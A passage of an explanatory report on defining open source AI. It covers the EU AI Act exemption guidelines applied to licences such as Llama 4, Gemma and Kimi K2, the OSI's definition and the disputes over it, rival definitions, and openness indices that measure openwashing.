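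It is less clear who asked for the looser clauses, paragraphs 84 and 88. Trade associations responded to the consultation, including The App Association, which represents small software developers (*Comments of ACT*, 2025). BSA (2025), which represents enterprise software companies, publicly criticised the reliance on a rigid compute threshold, but the Commission kept the threshold and raised it. Neither fact explains the two paragraphs, and the guidelines credit the consultation, the member states and a pool of experts collectively, so they do not show who proposed either one.

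The OSI probably did not ask for paragraph 84. It had followed a related argument over the Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook that providers can use to show compliance. According to a thread on its forum, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the Code's third draft in March 2025 made acceptable-use policies optional and freed open source developers from having to prohibit certain uses. Another participant worried that an exemption for open source alone would make openwashing more attractive. Paragraph 84 instead lets developers restrict use without losing the exemption, which is more useful to companies whose licences fail the OSI's definition.

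### The test applied to real licences

The guidelines don't name any actual licences, so developers have to compare their own licence terms with the paragraphs of the guidelines. The results for some well-known licences would be as follows.

| Terms | What matters in them | Does the licence qualify? | Paragraphs that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Users must keep the notices and may otherwise do almost anything | Yes | 88, if the developer also sells services |
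| Apache 2.0 plus an acceptable-use policy (Apertus) | Users accept the policy before downloading | Depends on what the policy forbids | **84** |
| Llama 4 Community License (April 2025) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; people and companies based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models | No | 79, 80 and 83 |
| Gemma Terms of Use (Google's Gemma 3, March 2025) | A list of prohibited uses that users must pass on to others | Uncertain | **84** |
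| Mistral Research License (Mistral Large 2, July 2024) | Research only; commercial use needs a separate licence | No | 83 and 86 |
| Modified MIT (Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name | Probably | 80, 82 and 83 |

Llama 4 fails most clearly, though its terms differ a little from the MEPs' description. The 700-million threshold applies to a company's size on the day Meta releases the model, so it mainly excludes a few existing giants, and a start-up that grows past it later does not need a new licence. The MEPs also objected to a ban on using Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had replaced that ban in July 2024 with a requirement to put "Llama" in the new model's name. The licence still gives EU companies no right to use its multimodal models directly, and both Llama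 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. A licence with that exclusion can hardly be open under a European law.

The Gemma terms are a better test of paragraph 84. Google bans using the models to help with dangerous or illegal activities, which is the kind of safety term the Commission had in mind. But it also bans pornographic content and automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. Automated decisions can threaten fundamental rights, but other parts of the AI Act permit many of them under conditions, so a complete ban may be disproportionate. Pornography between consenting adults does not seem to pose a significant risk to public safety. Google also reserves the right to restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the rules, which leaves much of the judgment to Google. Overall, the terms probably go too far, although a lenient official could read them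 differently.

The question does not arise for Gemma 4, the next generation, which Google released under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Nothing suggests the exemption was the reason, but the change shows that a large company can loosen a licence fairly easily.

Moonshot's clause is a borderline case. Paragraph 80 allows conditions that secure credit for the developer, and displaying "Kimi K2" on the screen is a form of credit. But paragraph 83 excludes usage restrictions that depend on a product's number of users. The clause is probably still acceptable, because the Commission's example of such a restriction is a requirement to obtain an additional licence, whereas a company that complies with Moonshot's clause needs no permission and pays nothing. A strict reader could object that paragraph 82 mentions only crediting authors and keeping a copyright notice, which is much less than a prominent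 label in a commercial product.

### Why the line is likeliest to move at paragraphs 84 and 88

A licence's text shows whether it bans commercial use or sets a user threshold, but outsiders may lack the facts about risk and business needed to judge whether a safety term is "proportionate" or a paid service "purely optional". The developer makes that judgment first, and the Commission may never review it. If a restrictive clause goes unchallenged, other developers can copy it and cite it as precedent. The Commission can also change its interpretation without a vote, since it has promised only to review and update the guidelines as necessary.

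There is still a good case for both paragraphs. The Commission says open models are exempt because they help research and innovation and because they are already transparent. A clause against weapons work does not make a model less transparent, so it does not weaken the second reason. Without paragraph 84, a developer who added such a clause would have more paperwork than one who left it out, which would be a strange result for a law that is partly about safety. Developers also cannot recall published weights, so licence terms are one of the few controls they have left. These terms give a developer grounds to sue, or to ask a hosting site to remove a harmful version.

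Licence restrictions bring only a modest safety benefit, because somebody building a weapon will ignore a licence. Clauses that inconvenience competitors are much more effective, since established companies have lawyers who read licences and assets worth suing for. A restriction with both effects will probably help the developer's market position more than it improves safety.

Paragraph 88 has a stronger economic justification. Companies that write open source software often earn their money from support, hosting and paid extras. If selling these disqualified them, the exemption would mostly benefit universities, charities and firms rich enough to give models away. A strict rule against monetisation would favour a company like Meta, which can pay for free models out of its advertising revenue, over a start-up that has to sell something. The phrase about premium versions is the weak point,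 because a firm could keep making the free model less useful and the paid one better while still meeting the wording.

A court could more easily reject paragraph 84 than paragraph 88 as inconsistent with the Act. Paragraph 84 softens the requirement for a "free and open-source licence", which is in Article 53(2) itself, and recital 102 does not mention safety restrictions among the acceptable terms. Paragraph 88 softens the ban on monetisation, which appears only in recital 103 and not in the binding articles.

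### What the AI Office has said and done since

The AI Office has added little on either point. In its 2026 questions and answers, the European Commission repeats the conditions for the exemption and refers readers to section 4 of the guidelines, but does not discuss safety terms. It says the licence must allow use "without monetisation" but does not mention that developers may charge for optional services, so a developer who read only this answer might conclude that selling support was forbidden.

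The answers cover enforcement in more detail. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary for civil society groups, notes that the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to continue them after August 2026. The AI Office calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If they are not enough, it can demand information or access to a model, require changes, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn.

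The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's formal powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, infers from the requests that officials expect providers to have written their documentation and appointed a representative by now. The open source exemption removes those duties, so a provider relying on it would presumably have to explain why its licence qualifies. As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not yet ruled on such an explanation.

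The Commission's attention has mostly been elsewhere. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described a test about incidents at AI laboratories, not licences. Staff are also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. They can hardly spend much time on whether a licence clause about pornography is proportionate when the developer would only save some paperwork.

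Officials have also had trouble with the duties that still apply to open developers. In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even in the mandatory summary of training data, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The August 2027 deadline for older models postpones most disputes over existing licences, since it covers Llama 4, Gemma 3, Mistral Large 2 and Kimi K2. Later releases built on the same pre-training run share that deadline, even under a new name. The Commission acknowledges that telling a new model from a new version of an older one may require technical details that are not public. A company that wants missing documentation for a later release may therefore not know whether it can complain yet.

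## Who defines open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) finished its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024, earlier than planned, partly because its partners feared that European regulators would otherwise write one without them. The European Commission wrote one anyway, and its July 2025 licence test does not mention the OSI. But the OSI is still the most influential custodian in the field. FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) notes that anyone can legally call a licence open source, but that people generally don't accept the claim until the OSI has approved the licence. In 2026 the G7 governments borrowed much of the OSAID for their own document.

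### How the OSI wrote its definition

According to its own account, the Open Source Initiative began work on a definition of open source AI in 2022 with podcasts and panels. It planned a year of public drafting in 2024, modelled on the last revision of the GNU General Public License, and a finished text in 2025. Its partners all worried that this was too slow. The board then set a deadline of October 2024 and added two conditions. Developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI all had to support the text, and it had to come with examples of existing systems that met the definition.

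In late 2023, participants at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four software freedoms to AI. In early 2024 the work moved online, and volunteers formed four groups, each studying one system that its makers called open: Meta's Llama 2, the research models BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision library OpenCV. Do Big Good, the consultancy that ran this stage, gave a role to everyone who volunteered, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for outreach to people such projects usually miss. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has published differing turnout figures. Its account of the process reports more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries, while its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) reports over 100 participants from 27.

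The groups worked from a list of the parts of an AI system, taken from a draft of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Members voted on which parts people need to use, study, modify and share a system, and the OSI sorted the results into four categories.

| Category | Parts |
|---|---|
| Required | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; architecture; weights; supporting libraries and tools |
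| Likely required | Code for preparing the data |
| Maybe required | The data used for training and for testing; a research paper; instructions for use |
| Likely not required | Code for evaluation; the model card; data for validation and benchmarks; any further notes on the data |

The OSI then set a cut-off between "likely" and "maybe", which it admits was arbitrary, and wrote the parts above it into draft 0.0.6 of 10 March 2024. Its claim that the volunteers decided against a data requirement is therefore only partly right. They ranked the data below the code, but the OSI chose the cut-off that left the data out.

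It chose that cut-off to test whether a definition that did not require training data would still exclude Llama, Microsoft's Phi and xAI's Grok while keeping Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States. From May to July, volunteers tested successive drafts on 13 systems. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Pythia passed, as did Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research project LLM360. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon needed only a different licence to pass. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because required parts were missing.

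The developers of all five passing models had made their training data available in some form, and only Pythia's data was in legal trouble. A rule requiring downloadable data would have excluded at most one of the OSI's examples. On this evidence, the compromise over data did little for the models that existed in 2024 and matters because of what it allows later developers to do.

The OSI left the most disputed question, training data, until last. On 10 and 11 October, 18 people met at a workshop in Paris to recommend how developers should design and license training datasets. The OSI published version 1.0 of its definition on 28 October, before the workshop's white paper was ready.

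### Information in place of data

The OSAID requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, under terms that allow any use. For training data, it requires information detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". An earlier wording, which a Mozilla executive was still quoting at the launch, added that this person would use "the same or similar data". Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a legal commentary, sets out what the information must contain:

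- a complete description of all the data, including data that nobody can share, covering its origin, selection, labelling and filtering;
- a list of the publicly available data and where to get it;
- a list of the data that third parties supply, and where to get it, even if they charge.

Suppose the start-up in Lisbon trained Sardinha 2 on a public web archive, a newspaper's back catalogue that it paid for, and its customers' support chats. To meet the OSAID, it would have to link to the web archive, name the newspaper, describe the chats in detail without publishing them, and release its filtering and training code. The AI Act's public summary requires much less. According to the commentary, the OSAID also has no exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to keep its sources secret and call its model open source can get the label but not the secrecy under the Commission's test, and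 can get neither under the OSI's.

The OSI's best argument for the compromise, made in its 2025 report, is that a model should not lose its open source status because its dataset accidentally includes a protected work, since any large dataset contains some copyrighted material. The OSI also notes that laws differ widely between countries, and that Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. Most people who build on a model need to check for bias, poisoned data or copyright problems, and a good description of the data may be enough for that.

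But the "substantially equivalent" standard is hard to apply to the support chats. However well the start-up describes them, a skilled outsider who cannot obtain them or similar data may not be able to build an equivalent model. Either the standard rules out models that depend heavily on private data, including the medical models it was meant to help, or "equivalent" has to be read very loosely. The OSI doesn't review individual systems, so there are no past decisions to show which reading applies.

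OSI leaders also describe the definition differently from its text. Tracy Hinds, then OSI's chair, told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that the preferred form for modifying a system includes "the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute". The 2025 report likewise mentions data information as a substitute when the data can't be distributed. Yet the definition asks for data information in every case. If the start-up's customers had all agreed to publication and the company preferred to keep the chats to itself, a description would still appear to be enough.

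### Critics who find the definition too lax

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded the OSI, thinks the OSI should have published a procedure for applying that definition to AI. He regards training data as source code. In *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024), he said that a separate definition for AI invites more, "maybe even one per company". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, argued that the OSAID erodes the meaning of open source and promised to stand for the OSI's board to repeal the new definition.

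The Free Software Foundation is preparing its own criteria, which will require the raw training data and the scripts that process it to carry the four freedoms. It accepts that a developer can have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. It would still class the resulting software as nonfree, though it thinks using it may be ethically excusable when it helps to diagnose disease. The OSI also accepts that developers can have good reasons to withhold such data, but it makes an exception for them in its definition. This seems to me the main disagreement between the two organisations.

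Some critics proposed a compromise. The opening post of *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, an October 2024 thread on the OSI's forum, suggests requiring the datasets but accepting ones that are merely public, such as Common Crawl, a huge web archive whose operators do not own the copyright in its pages. One participant supports the idea but warns that it would not satisfy Debian, the volunteer-run Linux distribution, because people do not always have the right to redistribute a dataset they can download. Another notes that Japanese law has allowed training on such data since 2009, so the legal obstacle depends on where a developer works.

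The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which the United Nations endorses, is an awkward case for both sides. The OSI lists it among the first organisations to endorse the OSAID, but Cassel reports that it planned to keep requiring open training data in its own standard. It apparently found the OSAID useful as a general definition but too weak for that standard.

### Critics who find it too strict or unnecessary

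Two Meta employees helped analyse Llama 2 while the OSI was drafting its definition, and later helped check the model against the drafts. After the OSI published the definition, Meta rejected it, and a spokesperson said there was no single definition of open source AI. Meta had a commercial reason to say so, but several critics without such a reason agree.

Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK but was speaking for herself, told Gall that AI is a changing market and not a single thing that anyone can define. She pointed out that nobody had to define "open source cloud" or "open source mobile". She would rather apply existing terms to each component, with perhaps a new definition for models. She also objects to the OSI's promise to keep revising its definition, because legislators take a risk when they rely on one that may change. Hinds replied that AI is neither software nor data and that the OSI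 had found a workable standard for it.

RedMonk's analysts, who study software developers, argue that source code is either open or not, but that AI has to be placed on a spectrum. The OSI disagrees. At its 2025 talks, its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, called openness a threshold that Linux and BSD both meet despite their very different licences. Maffulli is surely right that a law granting an exemption needs a threshold, because a developer either has to do the paperwork or doesn't, but this doesn't settle where the threshold should be.

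A year after the definition was published, Brock and Perens had still not accepted it. Perens told FOSS Force that the OSI's own anniversary report still listed openwashing as the main problem, although the definition was supposed to reduce it.

### Testing the charge of capture

In the forum thread, one participant alleges that the OSI "enabled Meta employees to cancel other voices" on training data. In the same post, the participant lists Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Intel and Meta as the OSI's most generous sponsors and argues that the definition matches their interests. These allegations are more specific than Schneier's charge that companies co-opted the OSI, and some of them can be checked.

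The OSI does depend on corporate sponsors for money. SoCal Linux Expo's *Historical Sponsorship Analysis* estimates that it raised $3.1 million from sponsors between 2014 and 2023, including $366,000 in 2023. Google is first on the list of its ten largest sponsors, which also includes IBM, Facebook, GitHub and Microsoft. The top sponsorship level in 2023 was $100,000, so one sponsor paying that much would have supplied over a quarter of the year's total. These are outside estimates, and they don't show what each company paid.

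Companies could also sponsor the work on the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Sponsor 2024* (2024) lists prices from $3,000 to $50,000 for that programme. The benefits are logo placement, publicity and speaking slots, including a place on a panel at the conference where the OSI would launch the definition. The prospectus offers no vote on the text, but a company can be heard without one if it speaks at every meeting, and most of the critics were not paying for speaking slots.

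Of the 32 drafting group members that the OSI names, six worked for large technology companies: two for Meta and one each for Google, Microsoft, Intel and Samsung. Both Meta employees were in the group of eight that studied Llama 2.

That group was also the only one that could vote minus one against a component. The discrepancy came to light on the forum in September 2024, and the OSI says that it removed the negative votes, recounted and got the same result. The recount doesn't fix the problem of the arbitrary cut-off, though, and Cassel reports that the Debian developer Sam Johnston, one of the OSI's most persistent critics, believes that some of the groups had in fact favoured open data.

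The results are harder to reconcile with capture. Meta and Microsoft paid the OSI, but their models Llama 2 and Phi-2 failed its definition. The OSI had designed its test to see whether the draft excluded those models. Of the sponsors in the forum post, only Google had a model that passed, T5, a research model from 2019. Maffulli later accused Meta in the *Financial Times* of polluting the term "open source". In board minutes from September 2025, the Open Source Initiative (2025) lists among its actions on EU policy the letter in which members of the European Parliament complained about models with Llama-style restrictions. So the OSI was lobbying for a narrower European rule, against the interests of one of its sponsors.

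Employees of the big companies also disagreed with one another. Two open source strategists at Amazon Web Services were among the first to attack the definition as too loose. One of them, Tom Callaway, accused the OSI of damaging the meaning of open source in the hope of applying the term to a "bigger tent".

Callaway's explanation fits the record better than the charge of capture does. The OSI would have little influence on regulators if almost no model met its definition, so it had its own reason to settle for a standard that more developers could meet, without any company asking for it. I would not rule out quieter influence, because OSI staff consulted stakeholders in early 2023 in ways that left much less of a public record than the votes did. But the sponsors' own models fail the definition, which anyone who thinks the sponsors bought it has to explain.

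### The 2025 board election

Members have no direct way to change the OSI's definition. The board approved the OSAID without a membership vote. Members and affiliated organisations can vote for some directors, but the result is only a recommendation. According to FOSS Force (2025), directors must publicly support the board's positions once seated, whatever they argue in private.

Kuhn ran for the OSI board in the spring of 2025 on a joint platform with Richard Fontana, a lawyer at IBM's Red Hat and a former OSI director. According to FOSS Force (2025), the most important of their four proposals was to repeal the OSAID. They also wanted to rewrite the agreement that binds directors. After voting closed but before announcing results, the OSI told candidates to sign that agreement. Kuhn (2025) complains in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that they had 47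 hours to do so, although Hinds had told them at an orientation session that only winners would need to sign.

Kuhn and Fontana returned signed copies with some of the wording struck out. The OSI treated this as a refusal and excluded them. It also excluded a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, who had signed after the deadline. Hinds defends the decision in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, arguing that the agreement had existed in its current form for five years and that Kuhn and Fontana had made themselves ineligible.

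The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) reports 47 valid ballots from affiliates and 148 from individual members, but leaves out the votes for the excluded candidates. One winner, Carlo Piana, was already on the board and firmly supported the OSI's recent direction in *A Vision for OSI's Future*. The OSI never published a full count, so nobody outside it knows whether Kuhn or Fontana would have won.

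This is evidence that a handful of directors control the definition and that the people who most want to change it cannot outvote them. It is not evidence of corporate capture, because Fontana, who was shut out, works for a company that belongs to one of the OSI's largest sponsors. But anyone who did want to capture the OSI would have few people to persuade.

In January 2026 the board decided, with one director opposed, not to hold elections that spring, according to its minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2026). LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) quotes the organization's explanation that the old elections were "performatively democratic", easy to game and representative of only a small group. A working group was due to recommend a replacement by September 2026.

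### Rival definitions and who paid for them

Developers and officials who don't like the OSAID have several alternatives.

| Definition | Who is behind it | Licence | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID 1.0 | OSI, with money from companies and the Sloan Foundation | Any use allowed | Detailed information |
| Model Openness Framework, Class III ("Open Model") | Linux Foundation, which companies fund through membership | Open licences | A description |
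| Model Openness Framework, Class I ("Open Science") | The same | Open licences | The datasets |
| G7 "Open Source AI" | G7 governments, with help from the OSI | Open source licence | The data, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| G7 "Open Weights AI" | The same | Open source licence | Nothing |
| G7 "Weights Available AI" | The same | May restrict use | Nothing |

Meta, Google, Microsoft and IBM are members of the Linux Foundation, the trade body that hosts Linux and many other projects. The foundation's Model Openness Framework grades a release by how many parts the developer publishes. Class III, the lowest grade, covers weights and documentation. Class II adds training and evaluation code, and Class I adds the data. White, Haddad and colleagues designed the framework to expose openwashing, and its grades give users more information than a single label can. But a graded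 scheme also suits companies that publish only weights, because even the lowest grade has "open" in its name. The overlap with the OSI is considerable. The OSI took its list of components from the framework, and Cailean Osborne, who co-wrote the framework, served in the OSI's Pythia group.

The G7's digital ministers published their typology on 29 May 2026 in a non-binding vision statement (G7, 2026). Under its terms, Llama 4 is only "weights available", because its licence restricts use. The G7 uses "open weights" more narrowly than everyday speech, where the term covers any model people can download. Sardinha 2, which has an Apache licence and secret training data, would be "Open Weights AI" to the G7, possibly an "Open Model" to the Linux Foundation, and open source to the Commission but not to the OSI.

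The Open Source Initiative (2026) says that its staff helped draft the G7 text over three months and took part in the negotiations in Paris. Much of the text comes straight from the OSAID, including the description of data information. The ministers went further in one respect, allowing developers to withhold data only where sharing is impossible. The OSI itself presents this as a restriction that the OSAID lacks. A developer who could share data but prefers to keep it secret can therefore satisfy the OSI's definition but not the G7's. The OSI had to accept the principle that openness is a spectrum, nine months after Maffulli had publicly insisted on a threshold, though the G7 text does keep a threshold for the name "Open Source AI".

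Meta may have paid for a definition too. Brock told FOSS Force in 2025 that she had seen a Meta-sponsored report with its own made-up definitions of open source AI and even of open source software. She didn't name the report, so it is unclear whether its definitions would have suited Llama's licence. Brock blames the OSI for opening "an unnecessary can of worms", but Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, more than a year before the OSAID existed.

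Meta may be changing how it describes its models. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), from a European forum on open source law, notes that Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark Open model on 15 October 2026 under a licence with commercial restrictions. Meta advertised it as the most capable American "open-weight" model. That term is more accurate than "open source", although the model would still fall one step below "open-weight" in the G7's typology.

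### The OSI's consultations in 2026

The OSI has been considering a revision for at least a year. In October 2025, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a conference programme entry, advertised an update on recommendations to the board for a new version. By then Maffulli was leaving. The Open Source Initiative (2025) said he wanted to expand his work on open source AI and data governance, while FOSS Force reports that some people attributed his departure to the election. Duane O'Brien, who had run open source programmes at Indeed and Capital One, replaced him in April 2026 and had not yet said what he thought of the definition.

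The main forum for revising the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a series of small meetings called Open Source AI Salons. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) held the first in Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. Participants come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and the OSI wants their views on the future of the OSAID and on its own policy priorities. In its invitation to the Raleigh meeting, *Open Source AI Salon* (2026), the OSI asks guests not to share the registration link, so that the discussion stays among a small group of experts.

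The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. This responds to a complaint from 2024, when some companies told the OSI that they could not take an official position in such a fast and public process. The OSI concluded that accepting only public feedback had discriminated against some stakeholders. Private meetings will probably produce franker advice, but outsiders will have no public record of votes to check for problems. In 2024, they found the extra minus votes in the Llama 2 group because members had voted under their initials in a public spreadsheet.

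## How many "open" models are open

The OSI doesn't check individual models against its definition, so outsiders have had to find out how often developers claim more openness than they deliver. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, have been doing this longest. Their *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) surveyed 40 text generators and six image generators that their makers advertised as open, using only what those makers had published.

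### Scoring a model on 14 dimensions

The researchers judged each system as open, partial or closed on 14 dimensions. Five cover the availability of the training code and of the data and weights for both the base model and the fine-tuned version that people use. Six cover documentation, including a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet (a standard description of a dataset). The other three are the licence, a ready-made software package and an API, which lets other programs send the model requests. Anyone could submit a judgement with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviewed each submission before publication. An open dimension scores 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and a closed one 0.

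Meta advertised Llama 2 as open source, but under the paper's rules it earns about 3 points out of 14, with no dimension fully open. Meta released scripts for running the model but no training code, which scores 0. It described the training data only as a mix of publicly available sources without data from its own products, which also scores 0. Users had to fill in a form to get the weights, so both sets of weights earn half a point each. The architecture description, preprint, model card and API also earn half a point each, and everything else scores 0.

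BloomZ, a chat model from the BigScience research collaboration, did far better. Its developers published the training code, documented the data in detail and described the work in several peer-reviewed papers.

Only a few systems, including BloomZ, Ai2's OLMo and LLM360's AmberChat, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third shared their weights and little else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed comparison. Systems from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low. Most systems in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion was open enough for outsiders to audit its data. They found legal problems and deeply problematic content, which is one reason other companies might prefer secrecy.

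These counts don't show what share of all models is openwashed, because the researchers looked only for systems that claimed to be open. The scoring also gives as much weight to a peer-reviewed paper as to the whole training dataset, and it counts some omissions twice, since a developer who withholds training code usually loses the point for documenting it as well.

### The index in 2025 and 2026

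In February 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) relaunched their comparison as a searchable website, the European Open Source AI Index. By 27 August 2026 it listed 123 systems, apparently from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, came first and Apertus second.

Large companies tend to be most open with their small, older or specialised models, and least open with the ones they compete on. Meta's speech recognition model is 16th on the list and its small MobileLLM is 17th, but Llama 4 is 86th and Llama 3 is 117th. Google's T5 is 21st and Gemma is 83rd. OpenAI's speech transcription model, Whisper, is 20th and gpt-oss is 61st.

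The scores can't show whether openness has risen since 2024, because the scoring rules have changed. The index has dropped the package and API dimensions, leaving 12 dimensions. In 2024, a "responsible AI" licence that forbids harmful uses could earn full marks. The later rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *main-database* reproduces, give full marks only if OSI-approved licences cover the whole project, including the data and the training code.

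The OSI's trials are a rough check on the ranking. Four of the five models that passed in 2024 are in the index's top 21. The fifth was LLM360's CrystalCoder, and the index ranks LLM360's Crystal 111th, one place above Llama 3.3. That entry may cover a later chat version or be incomplete, but two reviews of such closely related releases should not differ this much.

### Mistral Large 3 and Lumo

Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 December 2025. The same day, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of openwashing, saying it had published the weights but kept the training data secret, and had blurred the difference between "open-weight" and "open source". He found this especially jarring because Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter in favour of open data.

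Mistral's wording is inconsistent. Its announcement page accurately labels Mistral Large 3 "open-weight", but a help page quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* refers to the company's "Open-Source models" while explaining that the company does not discuss its training datasets. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* added to the confusion by calling the model "fully open source" because of its licence.

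The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records two sets of downloadable weights, worth 2 points under the published rules. The model card should get half a point because it mostly covers how to run the model. The licence should also get half a point because it covers the weights but no data or training code. The other eight dimensions are empty, so the total is 3 out of 12.

The entry has small mistakes. Its evidence link for the model card leads to a model from MiniMax, a different company. The entry also says there is no information about training hardware, although The Decoder reported about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Correcting that might add half a point.

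Lumo is last on the list. The Swiss privacy company Proton launched this AI assistant in July 2025 and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) concluded that nothing about it was open. The *Lumo AI* entry in the European Open Source AI Index lists no data, weights, training code or model card, and marks the licence as unclear.

Proton replied that Lumo isn't a model but a service that uses open models, including OLMo. Dingemanse answered that Proton had published code only for the mobile and web apps. Users can't tell which model handles a question, because Proton keeps its routing method and system prompts secret. Proton has a point, since a test designed for models doesn't suit a service well, and Dingemanse acknowledged that Lumo might not belong in the index. But a customer who reads that an assistant is open source will expect more than the app's code to be open.

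### Counting licences and missing data

Most public models are on Hugging Face, where licences are easier to count than disclosures. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 2.9 million models scanned in May. Almost 70% had no licence. Over two thirds of the others had an OSI-approved one, most often Apache 2.0, so roughly one model in five is labelled with an open source licence. Some of those licences are invalid, because uploaders have put Apache 2.0 on models derived from Llama, whose terms they had no right to change.

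Someone who uploads a model without a licence may not be claiming it is open, so a missing licence alone is not openwashing. Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University, therefore looked at about 20,000 models whose listings used the word "open". According to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), nearly 60% also had no licence, and around 23% had Apache 2.0. Toscano warned that the search had picked up models that didn't belong. He thought the sample was about a tenth of the platform, but RedMonk's count suggests it was nearer 1%.

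Toscano also found that companies were increasingly writing their own licences. Some of these point to an acceptable-use policy on a separate web page, which the company can rewrite later, so a model could lose its open source status without any change to its licence. The figures above are from 2025. Toscano presented a new edition of the survey in 2026, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

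Counting every upload equally is a poor guide to the models people use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the OSI's definition requires. Mozilla chose the sixteen and evidently left out Apertus, since the report's introduction praises the Swiss consortium behind it for releasing everything. Still, the selection alone is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of sixteen.

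### One model, seven verdicts

The verdict on a model depends on which dimensions a test includes and where it sets the pass mark.

| Test | What counts | Verdict on Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Whether people can download them | Open |
| Licence only | Whether the OSI has approved it | Open |
| Commission guidelines | Licence, weights, and basic information on architecture and usage | Probably open source, if training took no more than 10^25 operations |
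| G7 typology | Licence, weights, code and data | "Open Weights AI" |
| OSAID | Licence, weights, code and a detailed description of the data | Not open source |
| Radboud index with a pass mark of 50% | All 12 dimensions | Closed, at 25% |
| Training data only | Whether people can inspect it | Closed |

Outsiders can't check the condition in the third row because Mistral doesn't say how many tokens it trained the model on. The model uses 41 billion parameters per token, so by the Commission's rule of thumb its training would pass 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens.

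Openness scales that look equally thorough can also produce different scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives up to 6 of 18 points for downloadable weights and an unrestricted licence in its *Openness Index Methodology*. A model can therefore score 33 out of 100 before its developer discloses anything about training. On Radboud's scale, Mistral Large 3 earns 2.5 of 12 points for the same two things, or 21 out of 100.

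Liesenfeld and Dingemanse prefer a graded score because each simplification throws information away. A regulator could turn their judgements into a total, then into bands like the EU's energy labels, and then into "open" or "closed". The crudest method is to pick one feature. Almost half of the text generators in their survey look open if that feature is downloadable weights, but only a handful do if it is openness about instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They expect companies to lobby for whichever feature is easiest to provide and warn that a licence-only test gives lobbyists a single target.

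A legal exemption still needs a yes-or-no answer, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest a pass mark on the score. But a pass mark on a total is easy to game. Mistral could double its score from 3 to 6, enough to meet a 50% pass mark, without releasing any data or training code. It would need to document its training hardware fully (1 point), describe some of its code (0.5), complete its model card (0.5), and publish a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper that each cover part of the system (0.5 each).

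A law can avoid this by making each requirement a separate yes-or-no test, so that a good model card can't make up for missing data information. The OSAID and the Commission's guidelines both work this way, but they give different results because their requirements differ. A graded score is more useful to people choosing a model, such as the hospital that wants to summarise patients' letters, because they can look up the dimensions they care about.

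### Whether companies do it for the exemption

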